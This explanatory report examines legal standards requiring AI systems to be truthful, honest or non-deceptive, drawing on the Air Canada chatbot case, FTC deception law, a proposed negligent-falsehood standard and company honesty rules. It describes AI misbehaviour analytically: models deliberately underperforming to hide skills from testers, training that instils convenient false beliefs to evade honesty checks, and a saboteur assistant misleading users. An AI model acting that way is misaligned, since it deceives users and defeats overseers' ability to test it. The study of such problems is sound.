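# Legal standards requiring AI systems to be truthful or non-deceptive

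## What does it mean to regulate an AI system's honesty instead of its maker's disclosures?

Much of the law on artificial intelligence regulates what companies reveal about their systems, for example that a chatbot is a machine, that its answers may contain errors, or how the company tested it. A smaller group of rules and proposals covers what the system itself says, requiring its statements to be true or forbidding it to deceive its users. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes an early and detailed case for such standards, and parts of Chinese, European and American law now come close to them.

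A Canadian small-claims case illustrates the difference. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied for the refund, which the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

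Lawmakers who wanted to prevent a repeat could choose between three kinds of rule. The mildest is a disclosure duty, which requires a company to tell users or regulators facts about its system. New York nearly enacted one. The New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a notice that its outputs "may be inaccurate", with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user not shown the notice. The legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reported in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that November. Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports her objections that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach", covered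 artistic content that nobody takes as factual, and might violate free-speech protections. The two sponsors had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against state lawmakers, including them. Their bill would have required a notice alongside such allegations but would not have prohibited them. Air Canada could likewise have complied by displaying the notice, even though its chatbot gave a false refund rule.

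A duty of effort goes further by obliging a company to take measures towards accurate output, without requiring it to guarantee the result. The tribunal decided Moffatt's claim on roughly this basis, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its representations were accurate and not misleading. An airline that had checked its chatbot against its own fare rules, and checked again after every change, might have met that standard even if the chatbot still gave Moffatt the wrong answer. The tribunal did not say which measures would have been enough, and Air Canada had told it nothing about how the chatbot worked.

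Under an output standard, the law sets requirements for what the system says, and a company is responsible for any breach. In the strictest version, the refund answer is a breach because it was false, and the airline could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the system. Moffatt's loss would not matter either, so a passenger who read the same answer but never bought a ticket could also complain. Milder versions allow some false statements. For example, Evans and colleagues propose banning only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

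An output standard applies to what a chatbot says, but the legal duty always falls on a person or a company. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The duty could fall on the provider, which develops a model or offers it to the public, or on the deployer, which puts the system to use, as Air Canada did. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if it built the system without enough regard for truth, and the party instructing the system if the instructions caused the falsehood. They would sanction neither if the system reasonably relied on an outside source that turned out to be wrong.

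### Why a warning may not be enough

A warning helps only if it changes what people do. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers from AI systems. They distinguish between whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it, which other researchers often treat as one question. General warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed.

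In a randomised trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), the familiar label did not meaningfully change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice when working through diagnoses. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey of Saudi students, points out that the students in the trial already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, which left little room for the label to reduce their reliance on it. More trusting users might respond differently, but other evidence makes that hard to count on. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which people who knew that a decision-support system was fallible still tended to trust its output over their own judgement. In an experiment with 400 participants, described by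 Blanchard and colleagues, a standing disclaimer could make people rely less on bad advice but generally did not make them better at telling it from good advice. Few studies have observed actual customers using a company's chatbot, so it is uncertain how well these findings apply to a case like Moffatt's.

More specific information seems to do better. When researchers described to users where an AI system tended to fail, the users caught more of its errors. Source citations also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking cheaper. (They are no cure. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt contained a link to the page with the correct policy, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another.)

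But a company can give specific warnings only about faults it knows of. In the Air Canada decision, the earliest evidence that the airline knew about the false refund rule is an email of 8 February 2023, sent after Moffatt had supplied a screenshot. Until then, the airline could have warned only that errors were possible. Evans and colleagues describe a more worrying version of this problem, in which a company trains a system to win clicks or sales and the training may favour false statements that work, perhaps without the developers knowing. A disclosure duty works better for steering, which means deliberately designing a system's answers to serve an aim other than the one the user expects, because the company knows what it chose.

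### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

The way an AI system works helps explain why its provider may not know what it will say. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit the patterns in an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look up answers in a table of facts, although companies often attach a search engine or a store of documents to it.

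The result is fluent whether or not it is right. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model produces as if it were fact, without anyone having designed it to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. (Whether Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated in this sense is unknown; it may have been a simpler program with a wrong answer written into it.)

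It is tempting to blame errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make them. Their argument compares two tasks, producing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. Any model that does the first can also do the second: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. A model that sorts badly must therefore also generate errors, and the proof says how many:

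generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training text, which is expected to be small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model makes errors because it cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones for people it has hardly read about. As a rule of thumb, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

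Later training could teach the model to abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, but it has often taught the model to guess instead. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores also train the model to guess. Human raters also encourage guessing because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

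Whether the law can demand fewer falsehoods remains an open question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs, and infers that, if the proof holds, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucination rather than eliminate it. That inference seems too quick as a guide to lawmaking, because a statute on refund advice need not cover all possible inputs. And, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it is also useless. How strict an output standard can reasonably be depends largely on how often users will tolerate a model declining to answer.

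### How the law treats human falsehood

Most human lies are legal. Only certain kinds of falsehood lead to liability, and usually something besides the falsehood must be proved. Fraud typically requires that the speaker know a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and use it to get something from the victim. Perjury requires that a witness knowingly give false evidence under oath, though the prosecutor need not show that the lie did any damage. Defamation law protects reputations against false statements that reach other people, and how much fault the injured person must prove varies by country. Negligent misrepresentation, the rule in Moffatt's case, does not require intent to deceive, but the customer must still show carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss.

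False advertising law comes closest to a standard for AI outputs. In many countries, a regulator can act against a misleading commercial claim without proving that the advertiser meant to mislead. So far, though, such cases have mostly concerned what companies say about AI. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began a series of actions over deceptive AI claims. One company, DoNotPay, faced a $193,000 penalty for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence, which is a separate issue from whether the chatbot gave any particular client false advice.

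The intent requirement is hard to apply when the speaker is a machine. Evans and colleagues observe that these laws mostly hold people responsible for words they chose, but applying them to an AI system would mean holding people responsible for words they did not choose. If someone deliberately sets a system up to lie, a court can consider that person's intentions, but there may be no such person behind a hallucination. Harm is also hard to establish, because somebody has to trace it. Moffatt could do so with two fares and a price quoted by phone. Someone who picks up a false belief about history or medicine from a chatbot may never find out it is false, and would struggle to put a figure on the damage.

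### Checks before release and judgments after it

One way to apply a standard for what AI systems say is certification, which means testing a system against the standard before its release. Evans and colleagues note that the certifier needs extensive access to the system, a way to assess its overall truthfulness, and assurance that the company releases the same system it submitted. Because nobody can test every question that users will later ask, a certificate has to rest on a sample of answers and cannot guarantee that later answers will meet the standard.

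Adjudication means judging, after release, whether a particular statement or system broke the standard. An adjudicator can examine the exact sentence that misled someone if a record of it and its context survives. Moffatt, for example, had kept a screenshot. But adjudication comes late and happens only if someone notices the falsehood and complains. Evans and colleagues suggest that independent testers could partly fill this gap, much as consumer groups test products, by trying to elicit falsehoods from systems already in use and reporting what they find.

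Some duties are harder to check than others. An inspector can check for a required on-screen notice by opening the app. To check whether a company has made the required effort, the inspector has to read its test records. Under an output standard, someone has to establish what is true. That was easy in Moffatt's case because Air Canada's own website stated the refund policy, but no comparable source settles how a minimum wage affects unemployment.

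## How do truthfulness, honesty and non-deception differ?

Truthfulness requires a chatbot's statements to be true, honesty requires it not to lie, and non-deception requires it not to mislead people. The same answer can break one of these rules and satisfy another. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund rule to Moffatt, which would breach any truthfulness requirement. Whether it also lied depends on what it believed, if such a program believes anything, and whether it deceived Moffatt depends on whether deception requires intent.

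Evans and colleagues separate these ideas with formal definitions. Each has to hold for every statement S, and the arrow means "implies":

- Truthful: the system states S → S is true
- Honest: the system states S → the system believes S
- Undeluded: the system believes S → S is true

An honest system states only what it believes, and an undeluded system believes only what is true, so a system that is both must be truthful. A system that is honest but mistaken will pass on its mistakes. Nor does a true statement prove that the speaker was honest. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which James Mahon discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), guards interrogate a prisoner about where his comrade is hiding. He names the cemetery, believing this to be false, and the comrade happens to be there. A machine could also say something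 true by accident once or twice, but Evans and colleagues think that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too.

Real systems have these properties only to a degree, and a simple bound shows how much an honesty rule could achieve:

share of statements that are false ≤ share the system does not believe + share it believes wrongly

Suppose a chatbot does not believe 1% of what it says, and another 4% consists of sincere mistakes. At most 5% of its statements are then false, since some of those it does not believe may happen to be true. Even a perfectly effective honesty rule would remove only the 1% and leave the sincere mistakes.

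Honesty in this sense excludes both lying and bluffing, which is making a confident claim with no opinion on whether it is true. The language model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday can hardly have believed all three, so at least two of its answers were dishonest by this definition. Bluffing is not lying under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

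### True statements that mislead

A truthful, honest speaker can still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, which philosophers call palters. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

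A sales chatbot could do the same. When a shopper asks whether a laptop is reliable, the chatbot might reply that nine out of ten buyers gave it at least four stars, without adding that they left those ratings in their first week and that many of the laptops fail within a year. If the chatbot believes the figure it quotes, its answer is both truthful and honest.

Evans and colleagues leave this gap deliberately. They would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of their knowledge. But they consider this too vague for a standard, because developers would not know what it required and it would be hard to set up fair institutions to judge compliance. Their proposed standard therefore covers only false statements. It disregards why the system made a statement and how the listener took it, and it almost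 never requires the system to volunteer information.

They do suggest a partial remedy, which they call "truthfulness amplification". The shopper could ask the chatbot whether a trusted third party would judge its last answer misleading, and a truthful system could not falsely say no. The narrow standard always permits silence, so the chatbot could decline to reply, but a refusal would warn the shopper. This remedy only works if the shopper is suspicious enough to ask. Independent testers could ask routinely, but they would not see the answers a chatbot tailors to individual customers.

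### The case against relying on honesty

Honesty may seem fairer to require than truthfulness, because people generally blame a liar more than someone who is mistaken, but an inspector would have to find out what the system believes. Evans and colleagues expect that a good method would attribute to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Such a method might work for some systems and fail for others. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected could make it too opaque to inspect, or design it so that the idea of belief barely applies. Training could have the same effect without any bad intent, if a system earned more reward for false statements that inspectors could not identify as dishonest.

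A regulator could respond by certifying only the kinds of system whose honesty it knows how to check. Evans and colleagues see some promise in this, but warn that it could restrict how developers build their models, and that the added cost and inconvenience could keep some developers out of the scheme.

A large AI system may also have no single set of beliefs against which to judge its honesty. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. Similarly, a shop's chatbot might use one model to search the product records, a second to summarise them and a third to write the reply. If the summary omits a laptop's failure rate, the third model may sincerely call the laptop reliable, even though the records show otherwise. Under a truthfulness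 standard, no one has to decide which component's beliefs count. The company that built most of the system is responsible for the falsehood if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided it.

Evans and colleagues' most unusual objection is that a rule enforcing honesty alone could encourage false beliefs, a problem they call "strategic delusion". Suppose a company rewards a sales model for every laptop it sells and penalises it for saying anything it does not believe. If the laptop is unreliable, the model could comply by telling the truth and losing some sales. It would score higher, though, if training made it believe the laptop was reliable, because it could then mislead customers and still pass every honesty test. This could happen by accident, because training favours whatever raises the score. A developer could also induce the false belief on purpose, and then use the model only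 where that belief harms customers and not the model's own performance. If the developer could change beliefs on demand, the model might hold the false belief only during the sales conversation.

This argument about incentives does not establish how easily training could give a model one convenient false belief without distorting related ones. A model that wrongly thinks a laptop is reliable may also give bad advice about repairs, which the company would notice. But the worry is plausible because people with something to sell often come to believe their own claims.

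To avoid depending on beliefs, Evans and colleagues redefine an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. In principle, an investigator could check this by testing whether the chatbot would still call the laptop reliable if the laptop's failure rate were twice as high, or would praise a different laptop if the shop earned more from that one. If the chatbot's answers follow the shop's profit and not the facts, a false answer is a lie on this definition, even if the model is sincere. Evans and colleagues would still start with the simpler rule against negligent falsehoods and perhaps add checks on honesty or motive later.

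### Three definitions of deception

Non-deception is harder to define, because philosophers and lawyers disagree about what deception is. The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry requires a statement, made to another person, that the speaker believes to be false and intends the other person to believe. Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all, but narrower because it has to succeed. Someone can lie without deceiving anyone if nobody believes the lie. Sartre's prisoner also lied to his guards without deceiving them about where his comrade was.

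On the usual philosophical account, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. But the philosopher Joseph Ellin, as described in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, allowed that deception can be inadvertent. He also counted misleading truths, misleading actions and some deliberate withholding of information as deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can also mean keeping people from true ones. A chatbot that never mentions a product recall would be keeping people from a true belief.

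Intention is hard to identify in software. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) addresses this with a mathematical version of the philosophical account of deception. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false proposition that the first agent does not believe. The paper defines belief and intention by how agents behave, so the definition makes no assumption about consciousness. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it had observed the proposition to be true.

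*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates how intention is treated with a small game. A defender knows whether it is strong or, less often, weak, but an attacker sees only whether it stands its ground or retreats. The attacker does best to attack only when the defender retreats, so the defender does best to always stand its ground, even when weak. If the attacker were certain never to attack, the defender would switch to the honest policy of standing its ground when strong and retreating when weak. The defender therefore bluffs in order to prevent an attack, which makes preventing the attack intentional. The bluff is a deception because it also leads the attacker to wrongly treat a weak defender as strong.

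This gives a clear answer in a game with known pay-offs. To apply it to a chatbot, an investigator would have to work out which other answers the chatbot could have given, and what it would have said if the customer had already been certain to buy.

In American consumer law, a company can deceive without intending to. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. The FTC (1983) explained this test in a policy statement to Congress, and the FTC (2016) restated it. The agency does not need to find anyone whom the practice actually misled. Evidence of intent can still help its case, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company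 meant to convey it.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so literal truth is no defence. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading message either, so a notice like the one New York's legislature proposed would not necessarily protect a company. But the test does not cover every misunderstanding. An earlier decision, which the FTC quotes, gives the example of the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

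Applying this test to chatbots would leave large gaps, because the FTC wrote it for commercial dealings and materiality concerns choices about products. A false answer about the laptop's battery is clearly material, but one about the causes of the First World War probably is not, unless it affects someone's decision to use or pay for the chatbot.

### What a non-deception rule would add

A non-deception rule is attractive mainly because it covers palters, which are true statements used to mislead. The shopper who bought the unreliable laptop suffers the same loss whether the chatbot invented the satisfaction figure or chose a true but misleading one, so it seems odd for the law to forbid only the invention. A strict truthfulness standard might even lead a company to train its sales model to palter.

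Supporters can also argue that a rule against deception excuses innocent error, though Evans and colleagues' standard does too. A chatbot that repeats a wrong departure time from a railway's official timetable has said something false but has not tried to mislead anyone, and both standards would excuse it. They differ over errors that are innocent but avoidable. A hallucinated drug dose, for instance, may involve no intent to deceive even though the system could easily have checked it. The rule against deception would excuse that answer, along with most other hallucinations, so it is better suited to deliberate attempts to mislead.

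The FTC's approach still protects against misleading truths, and it doesn't excuse careless answers. But it requires someone to decide what a reasonable listener would have understood, one of the judgments Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is manageable for an advertisement that millions of people see in the same form, but harder for a private conversation, where the meaning of an answer may depend on everything the user said earlier.

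The table applies the standards to five cases. "Intent" refers to the philosophical account of deception and "FTC" to the 1983 test.

| Case | Truthfulness | Honesty | Non-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist | Breach | Breach, unless it believed the case was real | Intent: usually no breach. FTC: breach if material to a consumer |
| A sales chatbot gives the true but misleading answer about the laptop | No breach | No breach | Intent: breach if it chose the facts to mislead. FTC: breach |
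| A model says that it cannot do a task, although it can | Breach | Breach, if it believes it can | Intent: breach if it meant to mislead and succeeded. FTC: breach only if material to a consumer |
| A chatbot says "I'm not sure, but I think the museum opens on Mondays", and it does not | Depends on how the standard treats hedges | No breach, if the doubt is genuine | Intent: no breach. FTC: depends on the overall impression |
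| A user asks for a story and the model invents events | No breach | No breach | No breach, unless it passes the story off as fact |

Feigned inability is harder to regulate if the model says nothing and deliberately does the task badly, for example to hide a skill from its testers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that, on the traditional definition, a person who fakes a limp is not lying, because a limp is not a statement. Truthfulness and honesty rules also apply only to statements, so only a non-deception rule would cover deliberately poor performance. The FTC's deception test might still not apply, since safety testers are not consumers choosing a product.

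Taken literally, the hedged sentence about the museum reports the chatbot's own uncertainty, and that report may be true. But a standard that excused every hedged statement would be easy to evade, because a company could train its model to put "I think" before everything. Evans and colleagues look at whether the confidence is justified. In some contexts, they would treat a statement as unacceptable even if it were more than 50% likely to be true, because the system had expressed much more confidence than was justified.

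Fiction is easy for a person to judge but hard for an automated checker that compares each sentence with the facts. Any truthfulness standard has to distinguish assertions from stories, jokes and role-play, and the distinction can depend on the conversation. Under the traditional definition of lying, a novelist who wants readers to mistake a novel for a true account is lying, even though an honest novel could contain the same sentences.

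### The honesty rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Two leading AI companies have published rules of this kind for their own models. Both address true but misleading statements, which Evans and colleagues' standard omits, but neither promises that what its model says will be true.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes the company's general aim of making Claude "helpful, honest, and harmless". The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 states more specifically that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions deliberately created with technically true statements or selective framing. The rule applies to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role-play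 the user requested does not count as lying. This standard is close to the philosophical account of deception, which emphasizes intent.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Those are all facts about the model itself, so the value is closer to honesty than to truthfulness in Evans and colleagues' sense. A model that gave a wrong museum opening time in good faith would not violate it. Two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits",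 which is relevant to feigned inability, and had clarified how a model should respond when a user's question rests on a false premise.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who can set their honesty rules aside. OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction in the October 2025 Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but a user, or a business building on the model, can explicitly override a user-level one. That edition's rule against lying, which also covered deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, was at user level. A retailer could therefore, in principle, have instructed its chatbot to mislead shoppers without breaking the Spec's order of authority, though OpenAI's separate usage policies also restrict what businesses may do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition "philosophically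 and practically similar" to the old one and noted that users can still override user-level principles. Anthropic's constitution lets a business give Claude another name and personality or tell it to keep information confidential, but not waive its honesty towards users. This difference matters to lawmakers because a rule that a business can switch off gives that business's customers little protection.

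Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec, which relies on rules of action, with the constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to check, while character may be a better guide in cases that no rule covers. Neither approach guarantees that a model will behave as written. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* reports significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave. These documents are company policies, which the companies can rewrite at any time. A company that advertised its model's honesty and then ignored its own rules might still face FTC action, because the FTC counts failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices.

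## How would a standard against negligent falsehoods work?

Anthropic and OpenAI judge their models against rules that they wrote and can change. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that outsiders could apply to any company's system. It forbids negligent falsehoods. The standard covers statements that are too likely to be false, because nobody always knows what is false. AI systems cannot avoid every error, so a falsehood counts as a breach only if systems available at the time could have caught it.

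Evaluators have to work out what a statement claims, then judge how likely the claim is to be false and whether an AI system could have recognised this. The evaluators could be a panel of experts, a large group of volunteers like Wikipedia's editors, a set of trusted AI systems, or some combination.

### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose a travel company's chatbot tells a customer, "You don't need a visa, and the airport train takes around 20 minutes." The sentence contains two claims, so evaluators would judge each one separately, in light of what the chatbot had said earlier. They would also allow for loose wording, so "around 20 minutes" would be close enough if the train takes 23.

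Evaluators can use everything they know, including facts that emerged after the conversation, to decide whether the visa claim is likely to be false. The risk of error they should accept depends on the subject and on how confident the chatbot sounded. For some claims, such as a forecast of the weather on a particular day next year, evaluators can only estimate a probability, perhaps from past weather in the area. For others, such as claims about the effect of minimum wages on employment, reasonable people disagree so much that even a probability is hard to defend. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a confident answer to such a question as negligent, whichever side it takes, but allowing a tentative answer that mentions the disagreement. Giving a probability does not make an answer tentative, because a chatbot can express great confidence in the estimate itself, for example by claiming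 to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist.

To judge negligence, evaluators would consider only the information that was available when the chatbot answered. If the government had changed the visa rule that morning and not yet announced it, the chatbot's answer would be wrong but not negligent. If the travel company had the new rule on file but never gave the chatbot access to it, the company could be as responsible as if it had given access. Evaluators would disregard how capable this chatbot is, because otherwise a company could escape the standard by using a weak one.

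### Two tests of negligence

One way to find out what an AI system could have recognised is to put other systems built for similar purposes in the same situation. Evans and colleagues give the example of a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If almost all other sales systems would give a much more truthful answer, or say they do not know, the claim is negligent.

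This test is simple to explain, but it needs enough comparable systems, which may not exist in a new market or one that a single product dominates. Companies that use AI for sales may also share an incentive to let their systems exaggerate. Evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but building one for every field would be expensive, and they would have to decide how many lost sales are acceptable for the sake of honesty.

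The alternative is to score accuracy directly. Evaluators give each statement a number between 0 and 1, which for a clear claim is the probability that it is true. They train a varied group of benchmark AI systems to predict these scores, limiting their computing power so that the group fairly represents what AI systems at the time can do. A statement is a negligent falsehood if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score fall below a set threshold. The table shows how this might work for the travel chatbot, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.3.

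| What the chatbot told the customer | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visa needed, although the rule changed two years ago | 0.05 | 0.20 | Negligent falsehood |
| No visa needed, although the rule changed last week and most websites still give the old one | 0.05 | 0.60 | False, but not negligent |
| No visa needed, because of an obscure exemption that does apply | 0.90 | 0.20 | No breach |

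In the first case, the benchmark systems gave the claim only a one-in-five chance of being true, so the chatbot should have been able to detect the problem. In the second, they rated the claim as plausible, so it would be unfair to expect better from the chatbot. The third case shows why a low probability from the benchmark is not enough on its own to establish negligence, since a chatbot that had better information than the benchmark could then be penalized for a true claim.

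The standard needs a further exception for probabilities. If evaluators put the chance of an airport strike at 10%, the benchmark gives 40% and the chatbot gives 25%, the chatbot is not negligent, because its answer is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark's is.

Benchmark systems only have to score statements, not do other tasks such as selling products, so one group of them could be used in many fields. But people find it harder to score statements consistently than to say which of two is more accurate. Both tests also assume that evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging, which is less likely to hold as AI improves.

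### Ambiguous claims and half-truths

A statement can be true in one sense and false in another. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means height above sea level, but not if it means volume. Evans and colleagues would score each meaning and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way.

Suppose that 80% of listeners would take "biggest" to mean tallest, which scores 0.98, and 20% would take it to mean largest in volume, which scores 0.02. The weighted score is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.79, so the statement easily passes. In a conversation about the volume of mountains, the weights might be 10% and 90%. The score would then be about 0.12, and the same statement would be a negligent falsehood if the benchmark gave the same result. This method leaves some room for abuse, because a company could choose wording that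 misleads one customer in five and still pass.

Evaluators also need a way to rate a whole system, and a simple average of accuracy scores could make many half-truths outweigh an outright lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how false each claim is with this formula:

penalty = (1 − accuracy)^a

A flat falsehood has an accuracy of 0 and a penalty of 1 for any value of a. A half-truth, with an accuracy of 0.5, has a penalty of 0.5 when a is 1 but only 0.0625 when a is 4. Suppose one chatbot tells ten half-truths in a hundred answers, another tells two flat falsehoods in a hundred, and all their other answers are perfectly accurate. When a is 1, the first chatbot has the higher total penalty, at 5 compared with 2. When a is 4, its total falls to 0.625, while the second chatbot's stays at 2. Evans and colleagues think severe falsehoods deserve this extra weight because avoiding them would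 prevent much of the harm and because a system that is unsure can always say so.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects that this punishes falsity rather than harm. Someone who reads that the United States has three billion people will probably notice the mistake, but someone who reads 370 million may believe it. The critique shows how penalties could therefore increase harm. Suppose that a small error and a large error each occur once in a thousand answers and do the same expected harm, that the penalty for the large one is four times higher, and that halving the rate of either error doubles the rate of the other. A company minimising its penalties will halve the large errors and double the small ones. Its penalties fall from 5 to 4 units per thousand answers, but its errors rise from 2 to 2.5, so the expected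 harm rises by 25%.

The critique concedes that this exact case is unlikely, but a fine that ignores what a company gained from a falsehood will be either too small to deter a profitable lie or too large for a trivial mistake. Evans and colleagues avoid measuring harm because it is hard to trace. A legislature could reduce the problem by keeping existing claims for damages alongside the new standard, so that a customer who can prove a loss, as Moffatt did, can still recover it.

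### A rising standard, and who is responsible

The standard becomes stricter as AI improves, even if nobody rewrites it. In the visa example, the benchmark scored last week's outdated rule at 0.60. If next year's benchmark systems check official announcements more reliably and score a similar claim at 0.15, that claim will be negligent. A company that never updates its chatbot could therefore start breaching the standard. Regulators could also raise the threshold.

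Evans and colleagues want standards to rise as AI improves, because better systems will be able to comply more easily and to mislead people more skilfully without breaking a fixed rule. They would start with lenient standards so that the cost of compliance does not drive most uses of AI out of the market. Where a falsehood could do grave harm, though, they would consider a minimum standard that applies regardless of what current systems can do, even if that keeps AI out of the field for a time.

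If a travel company's chatbot states a falsehood, responsibility depends on the cause. The company is responsible if it gave the chatbot bad instructions or misleading information, and the developer is responsible if the model often ignored correct rules. A contract between them could also affect who pays. Neither would be responsible if the chatbot had relied on a government website that was wrong, but relying on an anonymous forum post would be no excuse. If the unreliable source was another AI system, that system may also have stated a negligent falsehood. Evans and colleagues would probably also count it as a negligent falsehood if a system broke a promise about its own behaviour, such as an offer to email the customer if the rules change, unless something unexpected prevented it from keeping the promise.

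### Using follow-up questions to expose misleading answers

Evans and colleagues propose follow-up questions, or "truthfulness amplification", as a remedy for true but misleading answers. A customer could ask the chatbot whether a third party would judge its last answer misleading. This works best if the third party's judgments are predictable, so they imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that publishes verdicts on many conversations. Once the firm has a track record, the question has a clear answer, and a false "no" would be a negligent falsehood. The customer could also ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Questions about why the chatbot chose its words are less useful, because evaluators would usually have only indirect evidence of the reason.

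Follow-up questions can also catch mistakes. A patient might ask a medical chatbot about the same drug in several ways and see whether the answers agree, although this fails if the chatbot repeats the same mistake each time. Certifiers could automate such questioning and reject any system that lies to defend an earlier error. Evans and colleagues think developers may be able to build systems that pass this test even if they cannot build one that never states a negligent falsehood.

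There is little evidence that this works. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, calls the technique promising but says it needs more testing. The review describes an experiment by Benton and colleagues in which people made a simulated business decision with the help of an AI assistant that was sometimes instructed to sabotage them. Some participants cross-examined the assistant without any training. Even so, 56% of those with the most aggressive saboteur made the wrong decision, compared with 19% of those with a helpful assistant. However, the saboteur was free to lie, while the proposal depends on a penalty for lying.

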